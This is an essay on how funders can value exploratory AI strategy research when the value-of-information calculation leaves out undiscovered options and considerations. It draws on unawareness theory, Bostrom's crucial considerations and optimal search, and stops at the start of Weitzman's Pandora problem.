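# How to value exploratory AI strategy research that may find options and considerations nobody has modelled

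## What does a value-of-information calculation leave out?

AI strategy researchers study which actions would make the arrival of advanced AI go better, and which of those actions should take priority. They might ask whether governments should slow the development of the most capable systems, or how far ahead of its rivals the leading developer should be. This research uses money and time that could go into acting instead, so funders have to judge what a study is likely to be worth before it is done.

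Decision analysts usually judge what research is worth by its value of information (VOI), which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Calculating it assumes that the decision-maker has already listed every available action and everything that might bear on those actions. This assumption does no harm for many studies, but some AI strategy research aims to find actions and considerations that nobody has listed yet.

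Two projects show the difference. In December 2022 Tristan Cook published a post on how much accurate forecasts of when AI will arrive matter for choosing the best schedule for spending on AI risk. It is listed on the *Value of information* page of the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The options are ways of spreading a budget over the years and the unknown is a date, so Cook could name both before starting. The philosopher Bostrom (2014) described a different sort of work in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave while directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He recommended more analysis to "find and assemble missing crucial considerations", and said this was why his group did the work it did. Nobody could have listed the findings in advance, because the work was meant to discover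 which considerations were missing.

From here on, a decision-maker's "menu" is the set of actions she has listed and can choose from. "Exploratory research" is research meant to find actions or considerations not yet listed, rather than to measure the listed ones.

### How the calculation works

The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Schlaifer's work of 1959 with the version in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer's of 1961 with the version in expected utility, and Howard's of 1967 with a third version, the highest price one should pay for the information. For someone who simply wants the highest expected payoff, the formula is:

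VOI = E[ max over a of E(u(a) | s) ] − max over a of E(u(a))

Here *a* runs over the acts on the menu, u(a) is the payoff of an act, and *s* is the result of the study. The second term is the expected payoff of the act that looks best before the study. The first term is the average of the expected payoffs of the acts that would look best after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result.

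A study therefore has value only if some possible result would change the choice. According to the EA Forum entry, that value depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. If the best spending schedule were the same whether advanced AI came in five years or in twenty, a perfect forecast of the date would be worth nothing for choosing a schedule, though it would be interesting for other purposes.

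Analysts usually begin with the value of perfect information, which is the most that any study of the same uncertainty can be worth. The lecture notes *Value of Information* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006) describe a clairvoyant expert who is never wrong about whether an event will occur. Perfect information is what she could tell the decision-maker. Real studies, such as surveys and trials, supply what textbooks call imperfect or sample information, which makes one possibility more likely without settling the matter.

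Information's value also has a lower limit. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian, someone who holds exact probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability theory. She can always ignore a result and do what she had already planned, which leaves her expected payoff unchanged, so picking the best act for each result cannot make her worse off on average. In a particular case, an honest study may still, by bad luck, lead her to abandon the right choice.

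Good's theorem needs several conditions, which London and Mohseni (2025) set out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. The information must be free, and the decision-maker's choice must not itself change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. She must be dynamically consistent, meaning that she will act on the result as she now plans to. Her prior probabilities must also be proper and countably additive, meaning that they sum to one and add up correctly even over infinitely many possibilities. When these conditions fail, learning can do harm. For instance, rivals may respond to the fact that someone has learned something. London and Mohseni also name two assumptions of value-of-information theorems that are mentioned less often, which are that the decision-maker's options are fixed and that her values are settled. Neither is true of anyone who commissions exploratory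 research.

### An example with a missing option

In an invented example, a funder can back one of two interventions. Intervention A yields 10 units of benefit for certain. Intervention B yields 30 units with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing.

| | B would work (0.3) | B would fail (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose B | 30 | 0 | 9 |

With no further research, she chooses A and gets 10. Suppose the clairvoyant tells her in advance whether B would work. Three times in ten it would, so she switches to B and gets 30. The other seven times she stays with A and gets 10. Her expected result is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, an improvement of 6. A's yield is certain, so there is nothing to learn about it, and no study limited to these two options can be worth more than 6.

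An ordinary study is worth less. Suppose a trial is right about B 80 times in 100, whether or not B works. The probability of a favourable result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and that result raises the chance that B works from 0.3 to about 0.63, which makes B's expected value about 19. She picks B after a favourable result and A after an unfavourable one. Her expected value with the trial is 0.24 × 30 + 0.62 × 10 = 13.4, so the trial is worth 3.4. That figure already allows for the 14 cases in 100 where a false favourable result leads her to choose a B that fails. A trial that was right only 53 times in 100 would be worth nothing, because even a favourable result would raise B's expected value only to about 9.8, and she would choose A whatever the result.

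*How Do You Value Information?* describes how GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, applies this reasoning. GiveWell explicitly models the value of information in many of its grants, and that value was a key reason it funded a randomised trial of eyeglasses distribution. The programme was already a known option, and the grant paid for a better estimate of its value. GiveWell adds that a disappointing result is useful too, because the money can then go elsewhere. Similarly, the funder above gains from learning that B works only because she is free to move her money.

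Suppose there is a third intervention, C, that would yield 40, but the funder does not know about it and nobody has listed it. A certain amount of exploratory work has a 0.1 chance of finding C (the discovery probability). How much is that work worth to her?

If she would otherwise choose A, finding C takes her from 10 to 40, a gain of 30, so a one-in-ten chance of finding it is worth 3. If she is going to learn the truth about B anyway, she expects 16 without C, so the average gain from finding C falls to 24 and the one-in-ten chance is worth 2.4. That 24 is the probability-weighted average of a gain of 10 over B if B works and a gain of 30 over A if B fails.

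So the two kinds of research partly substitute for each other. The study of B is worth 6 on its own and the search is worth 3, but together they add only 8.4, bringing the funder's expected value to 18.4. The missing 0.6 comes from the occasions when the search finds C and the truth about B no longer matters. At a price of 2.7, the search is therefore worth buying only if she has no study of B planned, since it adds just 2.4 if she does.

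Her own calculation would give the search a value of 0, because both maxima in the formula are taken over the same two options, A and B. She learns nothing about whether B works by looking for C, so her best choice is the same before and after the search. A more careful estimate of B's chances or a larger sample would not change this. If she ranks projects by VOI, the trial that is right 80 times in 100 scores 3.4 and the search scores 0, although someone who knew about C would value them almost equally.

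The onlooker can calculate the 3 and the 2.4 only because they know that C exists, what it yields, and how likely the search is to find it. The example also assumes that whoever finds C immediately knows its value, whereas a newly found intervention would usually need its own studies. Still, the example isolates the value of discovery, which the fixed-menu calculation omits. This is the expected gain from adding a new action or consideration to the decision problem.

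### What a discovery can change

C was a new row in the table, but discoveries can also change other parts of a decision problem. Economists who study unawareness (not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely) have classified some of these changes. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø) distinguishes new acts, new consequences, and new links between acts and consequences. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) gives examples of each. Modern hydraulic fracturing, developed in the late 1990s, was a new act. HIV/AIDS, discovered in the early 1980s, was a new consequence. The connection between Agent Orange and cancer was a new link, since people already knew of both the herbicide and the disease.

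For someone choosing what to fund, new consequences and new causal links have much the same effect, because both change what the existing rows of the table contain. It therefore makes sense to group them as one kind of discovery, a new possibility or causal link, alongside the discovery of a new action. Formally, they differ. Chakravarty and colleagues describe a state of the world as a complete assignment of one consequence to each act, so *m* acts and *n* consequences make *n* to the power *m* conceivable states. Two acts and two consequences make four states. Adding a third act makes eight, while adding a third consequence to the original problem makes nine. A new link leaves the number of conceivable states unchanged but gives positive probability to some that the decision-maker had assigned a probability of zero. Ordinary Bayesian learning only removes states or shifts probability among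 them, so it can't add states or raise a probability from zero.

*Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives an example with both kinds of gap, based loosely on an Australian episode of the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep uprooting it by hand, and the only uncertainty she recognises is whether the moth will eat the cactus. She has overlooked the possibility that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants. She has also overlooked other actions, such as using a targeted chemical or a different insect. In the real episode, the moth succeeded in controlling the cactus, though other biological controls introduced in Australia turned out badly.

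Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that test, an option can be missing because no one alive has the concepts for it or because everybody in the meeting forgot it. The test suits research funding well, since exploratory research may find either kind of option and the funder's gain doesn't depend on why it was missing.

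A discovery about consequences can be valuable even when it makes a funder's prospects look worse. In the earlier example, suppose A has an overlooked side effect, so that it would yield 2 rather than the expected 10. A funder who finds this out switches to B, which yields 9. Her expected yield falls from 10 to 9, but the discovery has gained her 7, because A would have yielded 2 whether she knew about the side effect or not.

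A discovery can also be new and important but worth nothing to a decision-maker, because it wouldn't change what she does. Steele and Stefánsson write that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers didn't know that the coal they might have imported instead would affect the climate. We would now count that as one of the best reasons for building the plant. The finding was momentous for science, but it would have been worth nothing to their decision because they would have built the plant anyway.

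The remaining kind of discovery is a new view of what matters. London and Mohseni illustrate it with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. When they think about why they want it, the arborist turns out to care about the seeds and the baker about the rind, so each can take the part they care about. No fact about the orange has changed. Their formula for the gain from such reflection is much like the one for VOI, the expected value of the best act afterwards minus the value of the best act now, except that the first maximum is taken over a refined menu of acts and the second over the old one. In AI strategy, a comparable shift might come from deciding that the interests of AI systems count. That would change the payoff of nearly every act in the table, including acts that nobody had thought to re-examine.

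### Crucial considerations

Bostrom calls the most consequential discoveries of these kinds crucial considerations. He defines a crucial consideration as one that, if taken into account, would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach about how to direct our efforts, rather than just require a minor course correction. He gives the example of a hiker with a map and a compass who is refining her bearing and working out how much water she can safely pour away. She then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which means the needle may be pointing anywhere and her work on the bearing is worthless.

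The hiker competently did something very like a value-of-information calculation over a fixed set of options. More precise compass readings would have been worth having if the needle had pointed north.

Bostrom also offers a narrower definition for people who hold a fixed standard of evaluation, such as utilitarianism: a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Faster computers might be such a subgoal, because they help with nearly everything. But Bostrom's best guess in 2014 was that slower hardware progress would be preferable. Faster chips would probably bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might also let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He did not consider the argument conclusive. If it is right, though, the payoff in that row of the table changes sign, and a study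 of how to speed up hardware most cheaply would have addressed the wrong question. The narrower definition covers new possibilities and links. Bostrom keeps the broader one for cases where the standard itself comes into question, including new views of what matters.

He gives several reasons why such considerations should turn up often when people try to do good on the largest scale. Billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives, and their experience has established the basics, but nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation through the arrival of machine superintelligence. He also suggests that we may be near enough to a turning point in history to make out some of what will shape the future, but still too far away for the right preparations to be obvious. Both reasons make it plausible that AI strategists in particular are missing important options and considerations,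 but neither indicates how many, or how often a given amount of searching would find one.

Some findings matter only in combination. Bostrom calls an idea a crucial consideration component if it does not overturn anything by itself but has a fair chance of being central to something that does. Such components are hard to assess with any method that values a project by the decisions it changes, because a component changes no decision when someone finds it, and its value depends on other findings that may also be missing.

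### Why a line for "other" does not repair the calculation

The funder suspects that she is missing something, so a natural response is to add a line marked "other" to the table, give it a probability such as 0.1, and carry on with the calculation. Modellers often do this, and they call the line the catch-all.

The probability is the easier part. To calculate a value of information, she must also know, for each thing she might learn, which act would then be best and what it would yield. She knows both for "B works", because she would choose B and get 30, but not for "something else is true". If "other" is a state of the world, she has to say how A and B would perform in it, and nobody has described it. If "other" is an act, she has to be able to carry it out, which she can't do until someone has thought of it.

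She can still calculate a number. Let V be the yield of whatever she would do if she learned that "other" had come true. The "other" line then adds 0.1 × (V − 10) to the value of searching, provided V is more than 10. If she assumes she would go on with A, V is 10 and the line adds nothing. If V is 40 it adds 3, and if V is 500 it adds 49. The result depends almost entirely on V, and to estimate V she would have to know her best response to a discovery she cannot describe.

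DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, traces the difficulty to the difference between uncertainty and unawareness. Someone who is merely uncertain can say exactly which outcomes she is trading off, but someone who is unaware of some outcomes can't. If she assigned a precise utility to a catch-all for the outcomes she hasn't thought of, it would be arbitrary, because she would have no reason to pick that number over many others. DiGiovanni also draws a much more radical conclusion, that we have no impartial altruistic grounds for preferring any action to any other, but one can reject that and still accept his point about the catch-all.

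In a 2025 objection that DiGiovanni summarises, Greaves and MacAskill deny that unawareness is a special problem. They argue that with unawareness, as with ordinary uncertainty, we lack information about the possible consequences but can still make trade-offs. This seems reasonable when a funder is choosing between A and B, because the funder has to back something and a rough allowance for the unknown may not change the ranking. It helps less with estimating the value of exploratory research, because the rough allowance is then the entire estimate.

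If unknown considerations are as likely to favour one act as another, a funder can ignore them when choosing between listed acts, but discovering them may still be worth a lot. (DiGiovanni disputes the symmetry, on the ground that each new discovery should also change what we expect of those still to come.) Suppose some unlisted consideration will either add 20 to B's expected value or subtract 20, with equal chances. B's expected value is still 9, so the funder is right to choose A for now. But if she could find out which way the consideration points, she would choose B at 29 half the time and A at 10 the other half, an average of 19.5. Finding out is worth 9.5, more than the clairvoyant's 6. That value depends on the size of the possible change, here 20, which is again a figure for something nobody has seen.

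The catch-all accurately represents awareness of unawareness, which means knowing that one is probably missing possibilities without being able to say which. To decide how much to pay for a search, the funder needs to estimate V from something other than a description of C, such as a record of what earlier searches found or a theory of how much an agent can reasonably expect from possibilities she has not yet conceived.

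## Can a discovery be given a value before anyone can describe it?

Any theory of V, the yield of whatever the funder would do after an unforeseen discovery, has to explain what she is valuing when she can't yet describe the discovery. If she could describe it well enough to say what it is worth, she would already be aware of it and wouldn't need to search for it.

Many economists attribute to people only the beliefs and values that show up in their choices, and people can only choose between things that someone can specify beforehand and deliver afterwards. Nobody can offer a bet on a particular event that no one has thought of. But people can bet on whether something outside today's list of known possibilities will happen, because anyone can later check what happened against the list. Karni and Vierø (2014) built a theory on such bets in *Awareness of Unawareness*.

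### A consequence called "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø start from the actions and consequences a person already knows about, then add one more consequence, *x*, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none, and the person doesn't have to know which.

In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines for the same condition. One has been in use for some time, while the other is newly approved and did better in tests. Each medicine either works or fails, which makes four states of the world that the patient can describe completely. Either medicine might also have a side effect that nobody has imagined. Adding *x* to the list gives each medicine three possible consequences, so the four states become nine.

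| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | works | fails | works | fails | *x* | *x* | works | fails | *x* |
| New medicine | works | works | fails | fails | works | fails | *x* | *x* | *x* |
| Probability (invented) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |

States 5, 6 and 9 have probability zero on the assumption that the patient trusts the old medicine's record and expects no surprises from it.

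Giving *x* a utility is harder than giving it a probability, because nobody can promise to deliver *x* in state 1, where nothing new turns up. In states 5 to 9, something new has turned up, so *x* is a definite thing. Karni and Vierø therefore let the person compare acts that deliver "whatever new consequence appears" only in states where one does appear. With this restriction, and axioms close to the usual ones for expected utility, they prove that her choices determine a probability for every state, a utility for each known consequence, and a utility for *x*. They interpret u(*x*) as her attitude to the unknown. A person with a higher u(*x*) is more excited by the unknown, or less afraid of it.

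Suppose success is worth 100 to the patient and failure 0. The old medicine works in states 1, 3 and 7, so it is worth 67. The new one works in states 1 and 2 and has a 0.1 chance of a surprise, so it is worth 70 + 0.1 × u(*x*). She prefers the new medicine as long as u(*x*) is above −30. If u(*x*) is −50, she takes the old medicine, even though she thinks the new one is more likely to succeed and would bet on it. Karni and Vierø point out that an observer who saw both choices could infer that she is aware of her unawareness. If she had only the first four states in mind, she would take whichever medicine she would bet on.

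The observer can also measure the probability separately. He offers her a prize if nothing unforeseen happens and asks which ordinary lottery for the same prize she finds equally attractive. If she names a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of winning, she assigns a probability of 0.1 to something unforeseen happening.

This differs from writing "other" in a conventional table. In standard models, an act can assign any consequence to any state, so one possible act yields *x* for certain. Choosing that act would mean choosing something nobody can describe, as if it were known to exist. Karni and Vierø add that standard models take the list of states as fixed, so an analyst using them cannot represent the probability of a discovery or how that probability changes after a discovery is made.

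### What a discovery does to old beliefs

Now suppose the new medicine turns out to cause hearing loss, which nobody had considered. Hearing loss becomes a third known consequence, *x* now means "none of these three", and the nine states become sixteen. The four states that the patient could already describe stay the same. Each state containing *x* splits, because its unknown consequence might be hearing loss or something still unimagined.

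The patient has to take probability from somewhere to give to the new states. Karni and Vierø's rule, which they introduced in 2013 under the name reverse Bayesianism, is that the old states keep their relative odds:

π₀(s) / π₀(s′) = π₁(s) / π₁(s′)

Here π₀ and π₁ are her probabilities before and after the discovery, and s and s′ are any two states she could already describe fully. Suppose she gives 0.1 to the states she can describe only now that she knows about hearing loss, and still gives 0.1 to something unforeseen. The original four states must then share 0.8 instead of 0.9. State 1 falls from 0.50 to about 0.44 and state 2 from 0.20 to about 0.18, so the odds between them are still 5 to 2. States 7 and 8 have each split into pieces, but the odds between their totals are still 7 to 3.

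A discovery can overturn a choice even if it leaves the relative odds of the outcomes already imagined unchanged. Suppose the patient had counted the unknown as 0, so she preferred the new medicine by 70 to 67. She then learns that it can cause hearing loss, which she values at −80. The new medicine now has a 0.62 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of causing hearing loss, so it is worth about 54. The old one is still worth about 67, so she switches to it, which makes the risk of hearing loss a crucial consideration in Bostrom's sense.

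The rule is less convincing when a discovery is also evidence about the old possibilities. If doctors learn that the hearing loss comes from the same mechanism that makes the drug work, then a patient who notices her hearing fading has reason to think the drug is working. A defender of the rule could separate this into two steps, becoming aware of the side effect and then learning from it in the ordinary way. That seems fair, but the rule covers only the first step, and strategic considerations often come with evidence.

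The theory also doesn't settle whether a discovery makes further surprises more or less likely. Karni and Vierø note that each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to explore, so people's sense of their own ignorance shrank. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but raised many more, so people could reasonably conclude that they were more ignorant than they had thought. The model allows for either response. A funder whose researchers have just found an important consideration therefore can't use the model to tell whether to expect more such findings or fewer.

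### Discoveries that keep coming, and new actions

Karni and Vierø deal with a single discovery. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to a person who expects to keep making discoveries. The number of possible histories then grows very quickly. With two actions and only one known consequence, there are 4 after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. A standard tree with 4 branches at each step would have 4, 16 and 64.

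The person can't make a plan for all these histories and be sure of sticking to it, because many of them contain consequences that she can only call unknown, and she doesn't yet know how much she will like or dislike them. In Vierø's model, she plans using an estimate of her future utility function and revises the plan when she discovers something. She may then abandon it while still thinking that it was right given what she knew when she made it. Similarly, a funder who pays for several years of exploratory work can sensibly commit to a first year and a review, but a detailed schedule for the third year would depend on a set of options that she expects to change.

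All of this concerns new consequences, but intervention C, the option missing from the funder's table, was a new action. Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work. The table has a placeholder, *x*, for an unknown consequence, so finding one splits only the states that contain *x*. A new action splits every state, including those without *x*, because none of them specified what that action would do. If a third medicine is found, the state in which both existing medicines work becomes three states, in which the third works, fails or does something unforeseen. The other eight states split in the same way, making 27 in total.

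Vierø kept the set of actions fixed too. She wrote in 2021 that awareness of unawareness of actions "has not yet been addressed", even for a single discovery. She mentions a related model by Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in which a decision-maker knows only some of the available actions at first but can play an "explore" action that may reveal others. They give conditions under which the decision-maker can learn to act nearly optimally in a feasible amount of time. So an analyst can model the search for unknown actions, but a funder needs to know what the search is worth to her today.

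### The chance of surprise and the value of surprise

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, come closer to that. They model an agent who entertains several theories of how her actions cause their effects and assigns a probability to each. Sometimes she observes something that none of the theories can explain. In one of their examples, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting that more hunting will mean fewer snakes. People start breeding cobras for the bounty, some escape, and soon there are more cobras than before. The governor had seen no value in exploring because he was certain of his theory. The funder's calculation gave the search for C a value of zero for a similar reason.

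The authors then consider an agent who knows that her theories may be incomplete but can't say how. They give her two further numbers. One is ξ(a), the probability she assigns to action *a* producing a surprise. The other is v*, her best guess at the value of her future after a surprise, whatever the surprise turns out to be. The value of an action is then:

VAL*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × K(a)

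K(a) is shorthand for the known part of the problem. It is the payoff she expects now plus the discounted value of choosing well later, averaged over the theories she is considering.

In the formal model, the list of actions stays fixed and the surprise is an observation that she can't explain. But v* is a single figure for everything that follows the surprise, so a funder can take it to include the value of actions that she would think of only then. The formula then reproduces the earlier result for C. A search with a 0.1 chance of raising her yield from 10 to 40 has ξ = 0.1, v* = 40 and K = 10, which gives 13. That is 3 more than she would get without the search, the same value of discovery that only the onlooker could calculate before. The funder can now calculate it without a description of C, provided she has a figure for v*.

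Exploration usually means giving something up. Suppose the best known project available to a funder of AI strategy research yields 10 and has no chance of a surprise. She could instead pay the same researcher to think without a fixed question. That project's predictable results would be worth only 8, but it has a 0.05 chance of turning up something unforeseen. If v* is 100, the exploratory project is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, and she should choose it. The two projects are equally good when v* is 48. This break-even figure is 8 + 2/0.05, the value of the exploratory project's predictable results plus the sacrifice divided by the chance of a surprise.

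| Chance of surprise | Break-even v* if the best known project yields 10 | Break-even v* if it yields 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 208 | 1,208 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 248 |
| 0.20 | 18 | 68 |

Halpern and colleagues remark that novelty becomes attractive only when the known part of the problem offers a low expected payoff. The table shows this effect. If the best known project improves from 10 to 20 while the known part of the exploratory project stays at 8, a 0.05 chance of surprise is worth taking only if v* exceeds 248. But "low" has to mean low compared with v*, and most of the effect comes from the gap between the known parts of the two projects. If both known parts rise by 10, to 20 and 18, and v* stays at 100, the exploratory project is worth 22.1, which is still more than 20. So a funder can't dismiss exploration just because her known projects are excellent. She also has to ask how much she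 would give up by exploring.

Because v* covers the whole future after the surprise, K must cover the whole future too. Suppose the best known project yields 10 every year and she discounts each year by a factor of 0.9, so that its whole stream is worth 100. A year of exploring yields 8 and leaves her free to go back to the known project, so its known part is 8 + 0.9 × 100 = 98. The break-even v* is now 138, which is 38 per cent more than the best known project is worth. In the one-off case, the surprise had to be worth nearly five times as much as the best known project. The required improvement is smaller here because she gives up 2 units for one year and keeps the benefit for good.

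The agent also revises ξ over time, using a rule called τ. If a fruitless year lowers the chance of surprise from 0.05 to 0.02, then in the one-off example with v* at 100 the exploratory project is worth only 9.84, and she should go back to the known one. The model does not specify the form of τ, so a funder must also judge how quickly to lower ξ when the research finds nothing.

Using a single v* for every action is a strong simplification. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that people often expect good surprises from one course of action and bad ones from another. She suggests that someone might expect AI's unknown effects to be good in radiology and bad in warfare. Her model therefore lets a person attach different unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible", to different acts.

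The difference can change what gets funded. Suppose two exploratory projects each have a known part worth 8 and a 0.05 chance of surprise. If surprises are worth 100 in the first and 30 in the second, the projects are worth 12.6 and 9.1, and only the first is worth more than the known project, which is worth 10. A funder who used the average of 65 for both would value each at 10.85 and prefer both to the known project. A drawback of Vierø's refinement is that outsiders can check whether something unforeseen happened, but not whether the person experienced it as the good or the bad surprise she had in mind, so disputes about v* are harder to settle than disputes about ξ.

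### Learning what one values

A funder may also discover something about her own values by reflecting on them. London and Mohseni prove a theorem about the worth of such reflection.

In their model, an agent considers an act and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out that she hadn't told apart before. She doesn't know in advance what the distinction will be, but she has a probability distribution over how good the two versions will seem to her afterwards. The theorem needs two main conditions. The first, which they call the refinement reflection principle, is that her present valuation of the act equals the valuation she expects to have after thinking about it. The second is that she thinks it possible that the two versions will differ in value. If the act is the best she has, then reflecting before acting has strictly positive expected value, as long as reflection takes no time, effort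 or money.

Suppose an act that can be done in two versions is worth 10 to her now. She thinks reflection is equally likely to reveal no difference between the versions or to show that one is worth 13 and the other 7. If she gives the two versions equal weight, they average 10 in either case, as the reflection principle requires. But after reflecting she can pick the better version instead of accepting a mixture, so she expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 13 = 11.5, and the reflection is worth 1.5.

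London and Mohseni also show that reflection can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without the agent having to weigh them against each other. An agent who cares about both honesty and compassion may face two acts, one more honest and the other more compassionate. If she looks more closely at one of them, she may find a version that beats the alternative on both values. She has a positive probability of finding one as long as she hasn't ruled such versions out.

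Like the use of v*, the approach uses a distribution over how good the finding will be instead of a description of the finding. It is less demanding than reverse Bayesianism, because London and Mohseni let the agent's old odds change as she reflects and require only that she doesn't expect them to change in a particular direction.

They suggest that their model could also cover wholly new acts if one treats "something I have not yet thought of" as an act and then refines it. The result is much weaker in that case, because the theorem guarantees a strict gain only from refining the act that is currently best, and a catch-all can hardly be the best act when nobody can carry it out as it stands. Refining any other act has value only if some version of it might beat the best known one. This leaves open how likely such an improvement is and how large it would be, which is what the funder hoped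 to learn.

When each round of reflection has a fixed cost, their rule is to continue as long as the next round's expected gain covers that cost. This assumes that the gains shrink from one round to the next, which seems reasonable for someone thinking harder about a familiar choice. The assumption fits crucial consideration components badly, because they matter only in combination. If finding the first component gains nothing, finding the second gains 10, and each costs 3, a funder following the rule would never start, although finding both would gain 10 at a total cost of 6.

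### Where would the numbers come from?

A sceptical funder could reply that v* is just V under a new name. She didn't know what to enter for V in the "other" line of her table, and she doesn't know what value to give v* either. Halpern and colleagues describe v* as subjective. Karni and Vierø derive u(*x*) from choices that a person is already disposed to make, so an observer could use their theorem to find out how a funder feels about the unknown. But a funder who consults it for advice learns only the attitude she already has, which may reflect her temperament more than the stakes.

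She is right about the numbers, because these theories don't imply that v* is nearer to 48 than to 480, or that the chance of surprise is 0.05 rather than 0.005. The axioms require her to be consistent, but a funder can be consistent and still be wildly optimistic about surprises.

The formalism is still useful, partly because it shows that a person can coherently hold a probability and a value for something she can't describe. Other people can test whether she does by watching how she bets. A funder who values exploratory work at zero because nobody can say what it will find is therefore judging that ξ is zero or that surprises would be worth nothing to her. Her inability to describe the findings doesn't justify either judgement.

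Splitting the estimate in two also helps, because different evidence bears on each part. The chance of surprise is a kind of frequency, so past finds are some evidence about it, and statisticians have long had rules for estimating it. De Morgan's rule, for example, gives the next observation a 1/(N + t + 1) chance of being of a new kind after N observations of t known kinds. Past frequencies don't show how much a find is worth, so that needs separate evidence. Two advisers who disagree about an exploratory grant can at least work out whether they disagree about how often such work finds anything or about how much its finds matter.

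Break-even values let funders compare one grant with another. The earlier exploratory project breaks even at a v* of 48. Suppose a second project has a known part of 9 and a 0.02 chance of surprise, so it breaks even at 59. A funder who would choose the second project over her best known one, but wouldn't choose the first over it, is treating v* as at least 59 in one decision and at most 48 in the other. She may have a good reason, perhaps that she expects better surprises from the second project, as Vierø's later model allows, but she should be able to say why she expects them.

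The theory also gives a rough lower bound for v* in one important case. If the surprise is just a new option that she is free to decline, and it reveals nothing bad about the old ones, her prospects can't be worse than they were before. How far v* exceeds that bound depends on how much one more option is likely to improve on the best she already has.

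## How much is one more option worth?

Suppose the funder's best current option is worth b. A search costs c and has probability p of finding a new option, and she will know its value, X, once she has found it. If X is less than b, she keeps what she has and the find adds nothing. If X is greater than b, she switches and gains the difference. The net gain from the search is therefore:

gain = p × E[max(X − b, 0)] − c

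The expectation in the middle of the formula is the expected excess of X over b. For intervention C, which was certain to yield 40, the formula gives the same 3 as before, minus the cost of the search. If a surprise only gives the funder a new option that she may decline, then v*, the value of her position after the surprise, is b plus the expected excess.

Only the part of the distribution above b affects the result. Suppose a find is equally likely to be worth 2, 6, 9 or 30, and b is 10. The expected excess is 20/4 = 5, all of it from the find worth 30. If the other three finds were worth 0, the average find would drop from 11.75 to 7.5, below what she already has, but the expected excess would still be 5. A search can therefore be worth doing even if most of its finds are useless and the average find is worse than her current best. For the same reason, a record of mostly useless finds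 is weak evidence against a search.

### Two distributions with the same average

The share of the distribution above b depends on its upper tail. For example, two distributions of X can have the same average of 2 but different tails. The first is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 2, so the chance of a find worth more than x is 1/x². It is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values account for much of the average. The second is an exponential distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/2), which falls much faster once x is large.

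The expected excess is the area under these curves to the right of b. For the Pareto it is 1/b when b is at least 1, and for the exponential it is 2e^(−b/2).

| Current best, b | Chance a find beats b: Pareto | Chance a find beats b: exponential | Expected excess: Pareto | Expected excess: exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
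| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

When b is 2, the exponential is the better distribution to search. The Pareto becomes better once b passes about 4.3, and when b is 10 its expected excess is more than seven times as large. The chance of beating 10 differs much less, at about 1 in 100 for the Pareto and 1 in 150 for the exponential. Most of the gap comes from the size of the win, because a find that beats 10 does so by 10 on average under the Pareto and by 2 under the exponential.

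A long search has a similar effect to a high b, because each good find raises the standard for the next one.

| Number of finds | Expected best: Pareto | Expected best: exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 10.4 |

After ten finds, the two searches look almost the same. Making ten times as many finds from there roughly triples the value of the best Pareto find but adds only about 4.5 to the best exponential one. So the shape of the tail doesn't matter much to someone starting a new field with poor options and a small research budget, but it matters a great deal to someone who already has a good option or is planning a long search.

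Thin tails are less discouraging if finds can be combined. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones and each combination as a draw from a distribution. He proves that if the number of draws grows combinatorially, even a thin-tailed distribution can produce exponential economic growth. Ten components have 1,023 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million. If each combination were an independent draw from the exponential above, the expected best would be about 15 with ten components and 29 with twenty, so the second ten would add nearly as much as the first. This is a reason to value Bostrom's crucial consideration components, which don't change any decision on their own. But somebody has to find the good combination among the million, and in AI strategy that could take far more work than finding the components.

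### When to stop searching

The gain formula values one search, but a funder can usually buy another if the first finds nothing useful. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* for a searcher he calls Pandora. She faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and known distribution of rewards. She can open them in any order and stop at any time, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

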